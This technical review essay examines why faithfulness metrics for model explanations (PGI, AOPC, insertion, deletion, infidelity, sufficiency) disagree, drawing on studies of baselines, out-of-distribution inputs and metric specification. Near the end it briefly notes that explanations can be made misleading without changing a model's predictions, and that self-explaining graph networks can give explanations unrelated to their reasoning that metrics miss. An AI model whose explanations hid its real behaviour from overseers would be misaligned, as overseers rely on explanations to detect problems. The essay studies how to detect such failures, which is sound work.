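Barr and colleagues used one synthetic dataset and four public ones, which cover income, credit risk, spam email and human activity. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network. They explained both models with integrated gradients and two approximations of Shapley values, Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP.

Each of the three methods ran with four baselines: the median of every feature, a sample of the training data, five examples from the opposite class, and the five examples closest to the input. The comparison also included random numbers, which should rank last, and, for logistic regression, the exact contributions (each weight times the feature's value), which should rank first. Everything was run three times, so each metric had 39 sets of explanations to rank for a network and 42 for a logistic regression.

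One of the three metrics, PGI, adds noise to the top *k* features. Another, the area under the ablation curve, perturbs features in order of attributed importance and tracks how fast the model's performance falls across the dataset. The third, bottleneck distance, uses no perturbation. It summarises the shape of each set of explanations and gives the best score to the set that is closest, on average, to all the others. It therefore measures resemblance to the majority, and Barr and colleagues warn that it will probably pick a poor explanation if most candidates are poor.

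Across both types of model, the rankings showed little consensus, and the choice of rank correlation made no difference to that result.

For logistic regression, the exact contributions allowed a more direct test. Using the synthetic dataset, Barr and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the explanations, giving more and more rows an explanation that belonged to another row. A good metric's score should worsen steadily as that share rises, but only the ablation curve's did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half of the rows had the wrong explanation, and PGI did not change in a consistent direction.

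PGI probably fails on such a simple model because weights differ from contributions. It gives higher scores to explanations that identify the features with the largest weights, which are the same in every row. An explanation taken from another row will identify these features about as well as the right one does, so shuffling should have little effect on PGI. Barr and colleagues do not give this reason, but it fits their design, and it implies that metrics can disagree even when the model is linear.

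The networks had no exact contributions to compare against, so the only certainty was that random numbers should rank last. Yet on the spam network, PGI ranked random numbers above integrated gradients with the median baseline. The best baseline for integrated gradients also changed with *k*. It was the opposite-class baseline when *k* was 11 or less, the training-data baseline from 12 to 41, and the median baseline above 41. Barr and colleagues note that theory gives no reason to prefer any particular *k*. When they replaced the Gaussian noise with a marginal perturbation, which draws new values from the data, the order of the baselines changed again.

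The ablation curve is also sensitive to settings such as how categorical features are handled. When a categorical feature such as occupation was split into one column per category, the curve did not fall steadily as it should. Treating those columns as a single feature brought the curve closer to the expected shape.

The metrics agree more on the top-ranked explanations than the overall result suggests. Barr and colleagues list the three best explanations according to each metric, and PGI and the ablation curve ranked the same three in the same order on all five datasets. (The lists include no exact contributions, so they presumably cover the networks.) All the disagreement in these lists comes from bottleneck distance, which does not measure faithfulness directly. PGI and the ablation curve did differ further down the rankings, but a bank that only wants the best explanation would have chosen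 the same one with either metric, at least with the settings used here.

### Changing only the perturbation

Barr's three metrics differ in several ways, so it is hard to say what caused the disagreement. Han and colleagues varied only the type of perturbation. They used a World Health Organization dataset on life expectancy and a dataset on home-equity credit. For each, they trained one linear or logistic model and three neural networks of varying complexity, then explained 100 test cases.

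They altered the *k* features with the lowest attributions, either by setting them to zero or by adding Gaussian noise, and measured the absolute change in the prediction. As with PGU, a smaller change is better.

On a life-expectancy network with three hidden layers, tests that set features to zero gave better scores to LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. Tests that added noise gave better scores to the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The results were similar on the other models and datasets, and when the tests altered the highest-ranked features instead.

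Han and colleagues present this result as an example of their no free lunch theorem. But it also matches the division between methods that report contributions and methods that report weights, and that division exists in linear models too. The experiment therefore shows that the perturbation can determine which method performs best, but not how much of the effect comes from nonlinearity.

Much smaller changes to the perturbation can also change which method ranks first. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and scored four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images. Gradient times input had the best AOPC score when they replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP had the best score when they used random colours.

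The two versions of AOPC remove the same pixels in the same order, but they only partly agree on which images a method explains well. Their rank correlation across images was between 0.58 and 0.77 for each of the four methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) similarly reports that deletion and insertion curves' rankings of attribution methods are highly sensitive to the choice of baseline.

### Consistency from image to image

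AOPC usually removes the most important pixels first, but an evaluator can also start with the least important ones, in which case a smaller drop in the model's score is better. A faithful attribution should do well in both directions, but Tomsett and colleagues found that the ranking of methods reversed. Gradient times input did well when the most important pixels were removed first but came last when the least important were removed first.

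An edge detector, which Tomsett and colleagues had included as a control, was among the best-scoring methods in the second test. It traces outlines in the photograph without using the network, so it cannot explain what the network does. It scored well because it gives low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over a patch of sky with the average colour removes little information.

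Saturation also contributed to the reversal. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. Gradient times input and SHAP both give some pixels negative values, meaning that those pixels count against the predicted class. Removing them should raise the score, but a score near its ceiling can barely rise. For both methods, removing the lowest-valued pixels first gave worse results than random removal on the full set of images, but better results on the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80% confident.

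Tomsett and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing, to check whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. A value of 1 means the order never changes, and 0 means it varies as much as chance would predict. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, whose rank was more stable than those of the real methods.

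Another metric, which changes one pixel at a time and correlates the resulting drops in the score with the attributions, had an even lower alpha, between 0.04 and 0.18. For attributions from the same method, its correlation with AOPC across images ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for sensitivity analysis, which uses the size of the gradient.

A low alpha could mean either that the metric is noisy or that different methods are more faithful on different images. In both cases, the average scores were a poor guide to which method would score best on the next image, even though 10,000 images made those averages very precise. This matters to a doctor checking one patient's diagnosis, who needs to know whether that one explanation is faithful. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network and describe their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, so the values may not carry over to other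 models.

### Agreement among 17 methods and 11 metrics

The largest comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), covers many more models. Its benchmark, LATEC, has 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which concern faithfulness. It includes images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. With three datasets and three network designs for each kind of data, LATEC covers 7,560 combinations.

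Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method were closer together than random ranks. On images, the ranks for occlusion, gradient times input and two other methods were significantly closer than random in only about 27% of cases, while those for Kernel SHAP and two other methods based on Shapley values were closer in a large majority of cases. These figures also include metrics for the stability and complexity of explanations, so they don't measure disagreement about faithfulness alone. The average spread of the ranks hardly changed with the dataset or the network design.

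Some of this agreement may be about explanations that are easy to reject. Kernel SHAP ranked 13th or lower on nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics for images, but Klein and colleagues ran it with only ten altered copies of each image, which is very few for estimating the importance of a grid of patches. Metrics could agree that such an explanation is poor and still disagree about which of the better ones to use.

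Metrics can rank the same method very differently. An attention-based method, which uses a network's internal weighting of different parts of the image, came first on pixel-flipping and 16th on IROF. Both metrics remove the most important parts of the image first, but pixel-flipping turns small groups of pixels black, while IROF replaces larger segments with an average colour.

Klein and colleagues publish the full ranks but do not report correlations between pairs of metrics. For point clouds, the ranks of the 14 methods that apply to this kind of data give the following Spearman correlations with pixel-flipping:

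| Metric compared with pixel-flipping | All 14 methods | Without the three attention methods |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| IROF | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Insertion | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| ROAD | −0.26 | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness correlation | −0.35 | 0.18 |
| Infidelity | −0.77 | −0.54 |

ROAD also removes the most important features first, but it replaces them with noisy values and measures the model's accuracy over many inputs. It ranked the three attention methods as the top three, while pixel-flipping ranked them last. Without those three methods, the correlation rises from −0.26 to 0.50.

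The second column may be more trustworthy because attention methods work only on Transformer networks, while the other methods' scores are averages over three network designs. If Transformers tend to score unusually well or badly on a metric, the scores of all three attention methods will rise or fall together, regardless of how faithful the methods are. Most correlations in the second column are positive but no higher than 0.50, and infidelity still has a moderate negative correlation with pixel-flipping.

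The infidelity result also warrants some caution, because Klein and colleagues rescaled the attributions and kept only the positive values before scoring them. This matters little for a metric that uses only the order of the features, but it can change the infidelity result, which also depends on the sizes of the attributions.

### Stronger agreement on document models

More recent evidence suggests that some metrics do agree. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, used 17 metrics to test 13 explanation methods on four models and eight datasets. The models classify scanned documents such as forms and receipts, label the words in them or answer questions about them.

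Five of the faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another: AOPC, a version of sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate (which compares attributions with the drops from removing features), and the area between two removal curves. A sixth, based on sensitivity-*n*, correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Changing the share of removed features from 20% to 40% or 60% made little difference to faithfulness correlation or sensitivity-*n*, whereas changes in *k* altered PGI's winner in Barr's experiment.

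The study's design helps explain why the agreement was so much stronger. Saifullah and colleagues grouped the features in the same way for nearly all the metrics, by word or by image patch, and used the same baselines to remove them. To try to avoid unfamiliar inputs, they chose the baselines that reduced the model's performance least when substituted for randomly selected features. The five metrics therefore measured the model's response to similar changes. The study did not repeat the comparison with different baselines for different metrics, so it does not show how much of the agreement depends on the shared baselines.

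The explanations also used the same baselines and feature groups, which may have helped occlusion rank as the most faithful method overall.

Two metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, showed no correlation with the rest. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's score changes steadily as features are altered in order and 0 otherwise. Even a tiny fluctuation results in a 0, and most of the explanations got one. Infidelity used added noise instead of the shared baselines and gave nearly identical scores to all the methods except the two based on attention. Because neither metric could distinguish between most of the explanations, their lack of correlation with the others doesn't show that they ranked the explanations differently. Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unsuitable for their setting.

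### Reasons for a low correlation

A metric that gives explanation methods nearly equal scores can still rank them differently from other metrics. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation (occlusion applied to single columns) on 32 datasets, using logistic regression and two types of model built from decision trees. They scored the explanations with faithfulness estimate and with selectivity, a metric related to pixel-flipping for which lower scores are better. They then grouped the results into ten bands by how well the models predicted.

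The averages for one typical band, on examples that all the models classified correctly, were as follows:

| Method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.91 | 0.488 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.45 | 0.500 |
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.495 |

On such examples, Kernel SHAP beat LIME on faithfulness estimate in all ten bands, while LIME beat Kernel SHAP on selectivity in eight of them. A rank correlation would count each of those eight as a disagreement, although LIME's lead on selectivity was never more than about 0.03. Feature ablation also had a high faithfulness estimate, but Pereira and colleagues point out that the method and the metric use similar perturbations, which raises the correlation. They combined the results for the three types of model, so their comparison does not show whether the metrics agreed better on logistic regression.

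The correlation between metrics can also depend on how researchers combine results. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric that builds a predictor from the explanations and checks how well it reproduces the model's output. The metric's correlations with established metrics changed when the paper ranked four explanation methods within each combination of dataset, model and data split. Averaged over 1,040 combinations, the correlation was 0.43 with infidelity and 0.45 with faithfulness correlation.

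Figures like these are the relevant ones for choosing an explanation method for a particular model, because a correlation across many datasets and models also reflects differences between them, some of which may have nothing to do with the explanations. Infidelity, for instance, is a squared error, so it depends on the scale of the model's output. Even so, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* acknowledges that its design does not separate the possible sources of a low correlation.

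Metrics can disagree even when none of them is flawed. In the loan example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency had a correlation of −0.5 only because they measured the effects of different removals. A study of a trained network might find the same correlation because one metric is very noisy, so readers can't identify the cause from the correlation alone.

High correlations are ambiguous too, because two metrics that use the same unsuitable baseline could agree closely and both be misleading. Ties can also produce apparent agreement. On the medical scans in LATEC, faithfulness correlation and two similar metrics produced the same ranking of all 17 methods. That ranking nearly matches the order in which Klein and colleagues list the methods, as might happen if the scores were nearly all equal. To find out whether a metric is wrong, researchers need explanations whose relative quality they already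 know, as in the shuffling test.

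## The view that unfamiliar inputs distort the scores

Removing features often creates an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a photograph with black squares or a sentence with most of its words missing. If the model's score then falls, it may be because the removed features carried information the model needed, or because the input is unfamiliar. Some researchers therefore see much of the disagreement between metrics as measurement error, because each metric creates its own kind of unfamiliar input, and the model's responses to those inputs may have little to do with what it learned.

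### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, like the readings of two thermometers in one room. Now compare two models:

$$f = x_1 \qquad\qquad g = x_1 + 10\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Since $x_1 - x_2$ is zero in every example, no test on ordinary inputs can tell the models apart. At (1, 1) both give 1. Setting $x_2$ to 0 leaves the first model at 1 but raises the second to 11. Setting $x_1$ to 0 instead lowers the first to 0 and the second to −10. Removal-based metrics therefore favour the attribution (1, 0) for the first model and (11, −10) for the second. The 10 could have been any number, because the training data did not constrain it.

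The training procedure determines how the weight is divided between the two features. If a developer fits $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ by plain gradient descent, every update changes both weights by the same amount, because the two features are equal in every example. The sum of the weights settles at 1, but their difference keeps its random starting value. A starting difference of 1 produces the first model, and a difference of 21 produces the second. If the developer adds a small penalty on large weights, the difference shrinks toward zero and both weights end up close to 0.5.

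Metrics can disagree when they evaluate the model on different unfamiliar inputs. For example, the term $10(x_1-x_2)$ could be replaced with $h(x_1-x_2)$, where $h$ is any function that is zero at zero. A baseline of 0 evaluates $h$ at 1 and −1, while a baseline of 0.5 evaluates it at 0.5 and −0.5. If $h$ is −2 at 0.5 and 0 at the other three points, then with a baseline of 0, removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 1 and removing $x_2$ has no effect. With a baseline of 0.5, removing $x_1$ lowers the score by 0.5 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2. The ranking reverses because of values of $h$ that the data don't determine.

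### Extrapolation in trained models

Real models behave similarly. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) studies permutation importance, which is computed over a whole dataset by shuffling one column and measuring how much the model's error grows. Shuffling correlated features separately creates combinations that never occur, such as a retired child, so the model has to extrapolate.

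In one of their simulations, the outcome depended only on $x_1$, which was closely correlated with $x_2$. They trained 100 neural networks on such data. The networks' predictions varied much more away from the data, where the shuffled points lay, than near it. Random forests instead made $x_2$ look more important than it was, because far from the data their trees averaged over training points chosen by either $x_1$ or $x_2$.

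Another simulation had ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked this pair too high, while linear models did not. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the test in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The random forest again inflated the pair's importance, but the neural network did not.

Borgonovo and colleagues give a more extreme example using Boston house prices. In a linear regression with interaction terms, the share of land zoned for large lots had the highest permutation importance, about 220. This fell to 0.72 when they restricted the shuffling to combinations that resembled real data. For one house with a predicted value of 6, SHAP attributed 448 to the property tax rate because the calculation included predictions as low as −1,000 for altered versions of the house. Extrapolation had little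 overall effect on the neural network and random forest they trained on the same data, so the amount of distortion depends heavily on the type of model.

### Training a model on masked text

Sara Hooker and colleagues earlier objected to removing features because an evaluator can't tell whether lost information or an unfamiliar input made the model do worse. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection fails for a single trained model. If the model's confidence falls when the evaluator replaces some features, then the replacement caused the fall. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

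Their own objection is that people misread such explanations. People expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data about which features count as evidence, but the model's response to unfamiliar inputs also depends on its random starting weights and on design choices that nobody meant the explanation to describe.

They imagine training the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of single words. An evaluator removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder for missing text, so every altered input is the same lone placeholder, which never appeared in the sentiment data. The model's score for this placeholder affects the importance of every word, and a different random seed could change that score.

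Hase and colleagues propose making the altered inputs familiar. For each training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words and has the original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets, but models trained this way lost up to 22.9 points less accuracy when random words were deleted. The method of deletion also mattered much less. For ordinary models on a dataset of film reviews, blanking out a word's numerical representation could lower accuracy by about ten points more than inserting a placeholder. In a similar test on another dataset, the training almost eliminated the differences between methods.

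The faithfulness scores also changed. One explanation method, random search, tries many sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. Its comprehensiveness was lower for the specially trained models on every dataset, by up to 24 points. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, its sufficiency (lower is better) rose from −1.5 for the ordinary model to 15.4 for the specially trained one. The negative value means that the ordinary model was more confident when given only a few selected words than when given the whole text. Hase and colleagues suggest that words that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find on unfamiliar inputs.

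The order of the methods changed less than the scores did. On SNLI, LIME rose from seventh to fourth of eight methods on sufficiency, while Hase and colleagues' local search stayed first. Some of the change may reflect a difference in the model itself, because a model trained to answer from a few words may use words differently. The experiment does not show whether comprehensiveness and sufficiency agreed better after this training, because the search methods look for a separate explanation for each metric.

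### Networks with a built-in answer key

It is hard to tell how much of a score comes from unfamiliar inputs when the network is an ordinary one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoided this problem by building networks with weights set by hand. Their main network identifies the most common colour in an image that has four coloured patches on a dark grey background. It detects each colour, counts its pixels and picks the colour with the highest count. Pixels of the winning colour therefore count for the prediction, pixels of the other three colours count against it, and background pixels have no effect.

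Zhang and colleagues added channels that activate on any colour outside this set and interfere with the count at random, to imitate a trained network's response to unfamiliar inputs. The channels do nothing on normal images. But the metrics replace pixels with pure black, which activates the channels even though it looks almost the same as the dark grey background to a person.

Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with three metrics, and repeated the test on a network that they describe as free of this effect. Their published ranks give the following correlations between the metrics:

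| Metrics compared | With the unfamiliar-input effect | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Insertion and sensitivity-*n* | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Deletion and sensitivity-*n* | 0.45 | 0.81 |

All three pairs agree better without the effect, as expected if unfamiliar inputs cause much of the disagreement. However, only eight methods were compared, and one of them, DeepSHAP, accounts for the whole rise in the first row because it moved from last to first on insertion. It is also unclear how well the comparison between the two networks isolates the effect. According to an appendix, the second network is still susceptible to unfamiliar colours and used simpler weights to count pixels, which could explain part of the change.

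Zhang and colleagues also compared each metric's ranking with the answer key. They report that without the effect the correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.42 for insertion, from 0.47 to 0.61 for deletion and from 0.65 to 0.81 for sensitivity-*n*. These figures are weaker evidence, partly because the first test scored attributions only on pixels that favour the prediction, while the second also included pixels that count against it. Correlations calculated from the published ranks differ from the reported ones, although they also rise. Deletion put the eight methods in the same order both times, so its higher correlation must come from the change in the answer key.

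Another of Zhang and colleagues' networks works on images with a black background, so replacing a pixel with black creates a familiar input. On this network, the three metrics had correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 with the answer key. The metrics had been adapted to the network, and the comparison included random and constant attributions, which are easy to rank last. Even so, the result suggests that the metrics can work well when the model can handle the replacement value.

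### How a baseline favours some methods

Many explanation methods also use a baseline, so unfamiliar inputs can distort an explanation as well as its score. In the colour-counting network, integrated gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' accuracy test when it used a black baseline and passed when it used the true background colour.

The metrics did not detect the failure in the test with the unfamiliar-input effect, where integrated gradients ranked first of the eight methods on both insertion and deletion but seventh against the answer key. A method that uses the same baseline as the metric can predict the effect of removing pixels and still misdescribe how the network handles normal images.

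Baselines favour certain methods even on linear models. Setting features to zero favours methods that report contributions, and adding noise favours methods that report weights, as in Han and colleagues' experiments. *Back to the Baseline* proves this for deletion scores. Making the altered inputs more realistic would not remove the difference.

The paper's experiments tested 11 baselines on ResNet50, a standard image network. The ranking of methods by deletion depended heavily on the baseline, while the ranking by insertion was much more stable. To find out why, the researchers measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, because insertion starts from the baseline alone. They conclude that insertion mostly rewards attributions that quickly make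 the image look normal to the network. A stable ranking can therefore be a poor guide to faithfulness.

This result is also a problem for the view that unfamiliar inputs cause the disagreement. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why deletion was the metric whose ranking changed most with the baseline, since most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

Finding a neutral baseline is difficult. Among the standard baselines the researchers tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. The network often predicted a class with confidence from the baseline alone, so a plain black or grey area that looks empty to a person may still influence its prediction. Retraining the model, filling gaps with realistic content and other repairs are meant to avoid the trade-off between removing information and keeping images familiar.

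In applied work, the cause of a disagreement is usually uncertain. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of two versions of a brain-tumour classifier. Insertion favoured one version (0.78 against 0.73), deletion favoured the other (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better), and a third metric gave both 0.57. Akter and colleagues mention unfamiliar inputs as a possible problem, but the metrics also differ in other ways, and they did not design the study to separate the effects of these differences.

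### Strange inputs as real behaviour

The main reply is that a model's response to an unfamiliar input is still part of its behavior. If faithfulness means describing the model accurately, then (11, −10) is a faithful attribution for the second thermometer model and (1, 0) is not. When the second thermometer breaks and reads 0, the model's output jumps from 1 to 11, and an overseer who had seen only the attribution (1, 0) would have had no warning. Such inputs occur in deployment, where sensors break, new kinds of customers appear and people design inputs to cause trouble.

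By this reasoning, the answer key in the colour-counting experiment relies on a disputed assumption. It assigns background pixels zero importance because the network does not use them on normal images. But painting the background black does change the output of the network with the extra channels, so a metric that responds to this change is measuring a real property of that network.

The reply is strongest for strange inputs that are likely to occur. Sensors commonly fail by reading 0, but a camera is unlikely to produce a photograph whose pixels have turned black in order of their attributed importance. An overseer worried about broken sensors would do better to test the model on readings from broken sensors than to rely on a general-purpose baseline. Because training doesn't determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, someone can also make its explanations misleading without changing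 its predictions on ordinary data.

Under the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a faithful attribution must predict the effects of a set of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained to handle those changes. By this definition, (11, −10) is not faithful to the second thermometer model, even though it predicts the effect of every removal exactly. Shanklin and colleagues instead treat the choice of perturbations as part of a metric's specification, so an evaluator can deliberately choose strange inputs.

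### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who work on Shapley values have had a similar debate. To calculate them, an evaluator needs the model's expected score when only the features in a set $S$ are known, and there are two ways to define it:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big] \qquad\quad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

The observational version, on the left, fills in the unknown features with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. The interventional version sets the known features and draws the others independently of them, which breaks any correlation between the two groups and can create impossible inputs.

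This choice can greatly change the attributions, as the thermometer models show. Suppose both readings average 0 and the current input is (1, 1). The interventional Shapley values are (1, 0) for the first model and (11, −10) for the second. The observational version accounts for the fact that each reading reveals the other, so knowing either one raises the expected score from 0 to 1. The credit is therefore split equally, giving (0.5, 0.5) for both models. This attribution doesn't depend on behaviour that training didn't determine, but it gives half the credit to a thermometer that the first model ignores.

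Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the purpose. In one example, they trained a linear model to predict mortality from four features, including age and blood pressure. The observational values also gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it is correlated with features that the model did use. That is an error if the aim is to list the model's inputs, but it could help an auditor discover that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out.

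They then tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, they took a model of loan defaults, set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Such a model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes.

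Each result follows largely from how Chen and colleagues set up the task. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed is an intervention, and for a linear model the interventional values identify the features that will move the prediction most. The gene test scores explanations on whether they find the causes of the drug response, whether or not the model uses them. Interventional values did about as well with a different model, which spread its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

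Chen and colleagues conclude that staying true to the model is better for most uses of explanations, where the aim is to explain the model. This also fits the US rule on reasons for denying credit, because an observational attribution could name a factor that the bank's model never uses. An interventional attribution avoids that error, but its numbers may depend on how the model scores applicants who could not exist.

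The two versions give the same values when features are independent. If features are correlated, a metric that keeps altered inputs realistic can rank explanations differently from one that changes features independently, even if both measure the model's responses without error.

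## The view that the metrics answer different questions

Suppose an explanation of the loan decision consists of the single word "savings". A reader could take it to mean that the applicant's score depended on savings, which is true, or that savings were enough for a high score, which is false because savings have little effect in that model without a long credit history. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so the two metrics can disagree and both be correct.

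Shanklin and colleagues make the fullest case that the metrics answer different questions. They argue that "faithful" means accurate about the model's behaviour, but does not specify which claim about that behaviour an evaluator should check.

### Three metrics with three different winners

Their argument starts from a definition. Two metrics $F$ and $F'$ are rank-non-equivalent if there is some model score, some input and some pair of explanations $e$ and $e'$ of the same output for which

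$$e \succ_F e' \quad\text{and}\quad e' \succ_{F'} e$$

where $e \succ_F e'$ means that $F$ rates $e$ as strictly more faithful. Ties don't count, and neither do differences in the size of a lead.

Their example has four features that are either on or off. The score is 20 with all of them on, and turning off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features on, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. They compare three attributions, using the top two features of each as its rationale:

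| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it ranks last on the other two metrics because features 1 and 2 add almost nothing to the score without the others. The model is monotonic, meaning that turning a feature off never raises the score.

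### The parts of a specification

To locate the differences between metrics, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form:

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original. The assessment rule $\ell$ determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. A specification, $\Sigma$, is a choice of all three.

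Infidelity shows how this works. Take the attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) from the table.

1. For the comparisons, the evaluator draws a perturbation $I$ and compares $x$ with $x-I$. In this example, each draw turns off one of the four features, with equal probability.
2. For the assessment, the evaluator takes the drop that the attribution predicts, subtracts the drop that occurs, squares the result and puts a minus sign in front so that larger values are better. Feature 1 has an attribution of 2 but causes a drop of 12, so the assessment is −100. The other three assessments are −1, −1 and 0.
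3. For the aggregation, the evaluator takes the mean, −25.5, which is the infidelity with its sign reversed.

Changing any of these parts changes the question the evaluator is asking. For instance, turning off two features at a time would test predictions about pairs. The aggregation rule determines how strictly the claim has to hold. Suppose one attribution is correct for three features and wrong by 4 for the last, while another is wrong by 2.5 for all four. The first has the lower mean squared error (4 against 6.25), but an evaluator who cares about the worst case would prefer the second, because its largest squared error is lower (6.25 against 16).

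Shanklin and colleagues also set limits on what counts as a specification. The evaluator may not pick the altered inputs by looking at how the model responds to them, and the assessment may use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. Improving one assessment must never lower the total. A rebuilt metric must also rank every pair of explanations as the original does. They rebuild eight metrics in this way and sort them into three families:

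| Family | What the evaluator checks | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Whether the attributions predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Whether disturbing the important features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | Whether the important features keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

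Metrics in the same family can still disagree. AOPC and comprehensiveness share an assessment rule but use different comparisons, and PGI counts a rise in the score as much as a fall.

The families also only partly predict which metrics agree in experiments. In the DocXEval study of document models, metrics from all three families used the same baselines and feature groups, and they agreed strongly. This suggests that on real models, the choice of altered inputs can matter more than whether a metric measures dependence or retained support.

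### Rival concepts, different specifications or different indicators

Shanklin and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of measurement in the social sciences. Researchers who measure something differently may have rival concepts of it. One researcher might call an explanation faithful only if the network's internal computation runs through it, while another might require only that removing the named features lowers the score.

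Alternatively, researchers may share a concept of faithfulness, that an explanation must be accurate about the model's responses, but test different claims about those responses for different uses.

Metrics may instead estimate exactly the same quantity with different indicators, such as two sampling schemes that approximate the same set of altered inputs. The disagreement is a measurement error only in this case, and researchers can reduce it by checking the indicators against each other. According to the view that unfamiliar inputs distort the scores, much of the disagreement is error of this kind.

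Shanklin and colleagues think that most of the disagreement comes from specification. Their evidence is that all eight rebuilt metrics judge explanations by the same standard, the model's scores, but each formula defines a different quantity instead of estimating a shared one. They also argue, independently of the rebuilding, that an explanation must make a definite claim before its accuracy can be checked, and that neither a rationale nor an attribution makes one on its own. A reader can treat an attribution as a forecast of changes in the score, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out a few features.

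This second argument is the stronger one. The rebuilding can't reveal rival concepts, because the rules for a specification exclude any metric that requires retraining the model or access to its internals. An exact formula also doesn't show that its users want that quantity for its own sake. An engineer who paints pixels black may only want to approximate the absence of information, and would then regard a change of ranking under another colour as an error. Shanklin and colleagues partly accept this point, allowing that the choice of baseline could be a matter of specification or of measurement, depending on the setting.

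Work on graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules as points joined by edges, supports the idea that the metrics share a form but differ in content. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) fits seven metrics into one template and proves that, for some networks and graphs, changing the permitted alterations can move an explanation's score across the full scale. In an experiment on one synthetic dataset, explanations from a network called LECI scored higher than those from one called GSAT under one set of alterations (81 to 78) and lower under another (82 to 84). Those gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the theorem is better evidence than the experiment.

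The same paper shows that some metrics are simply poor. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several metrics of necessity, which test whether altering an explanation changes the output, do not account for how many irrelevant edges the explanation contains. When they enlarged an explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, one such metric rose only from 18 to 21, while their replacement fell from 54 to 34. An evaluator who wants an explanation to contain only relevant edges has no reason to use the older metric. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, a later paper, reports a more serious failure. It finds that graph networks designed to produce their own explanations can give ones unrelated to how they reach their answers, and that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this.

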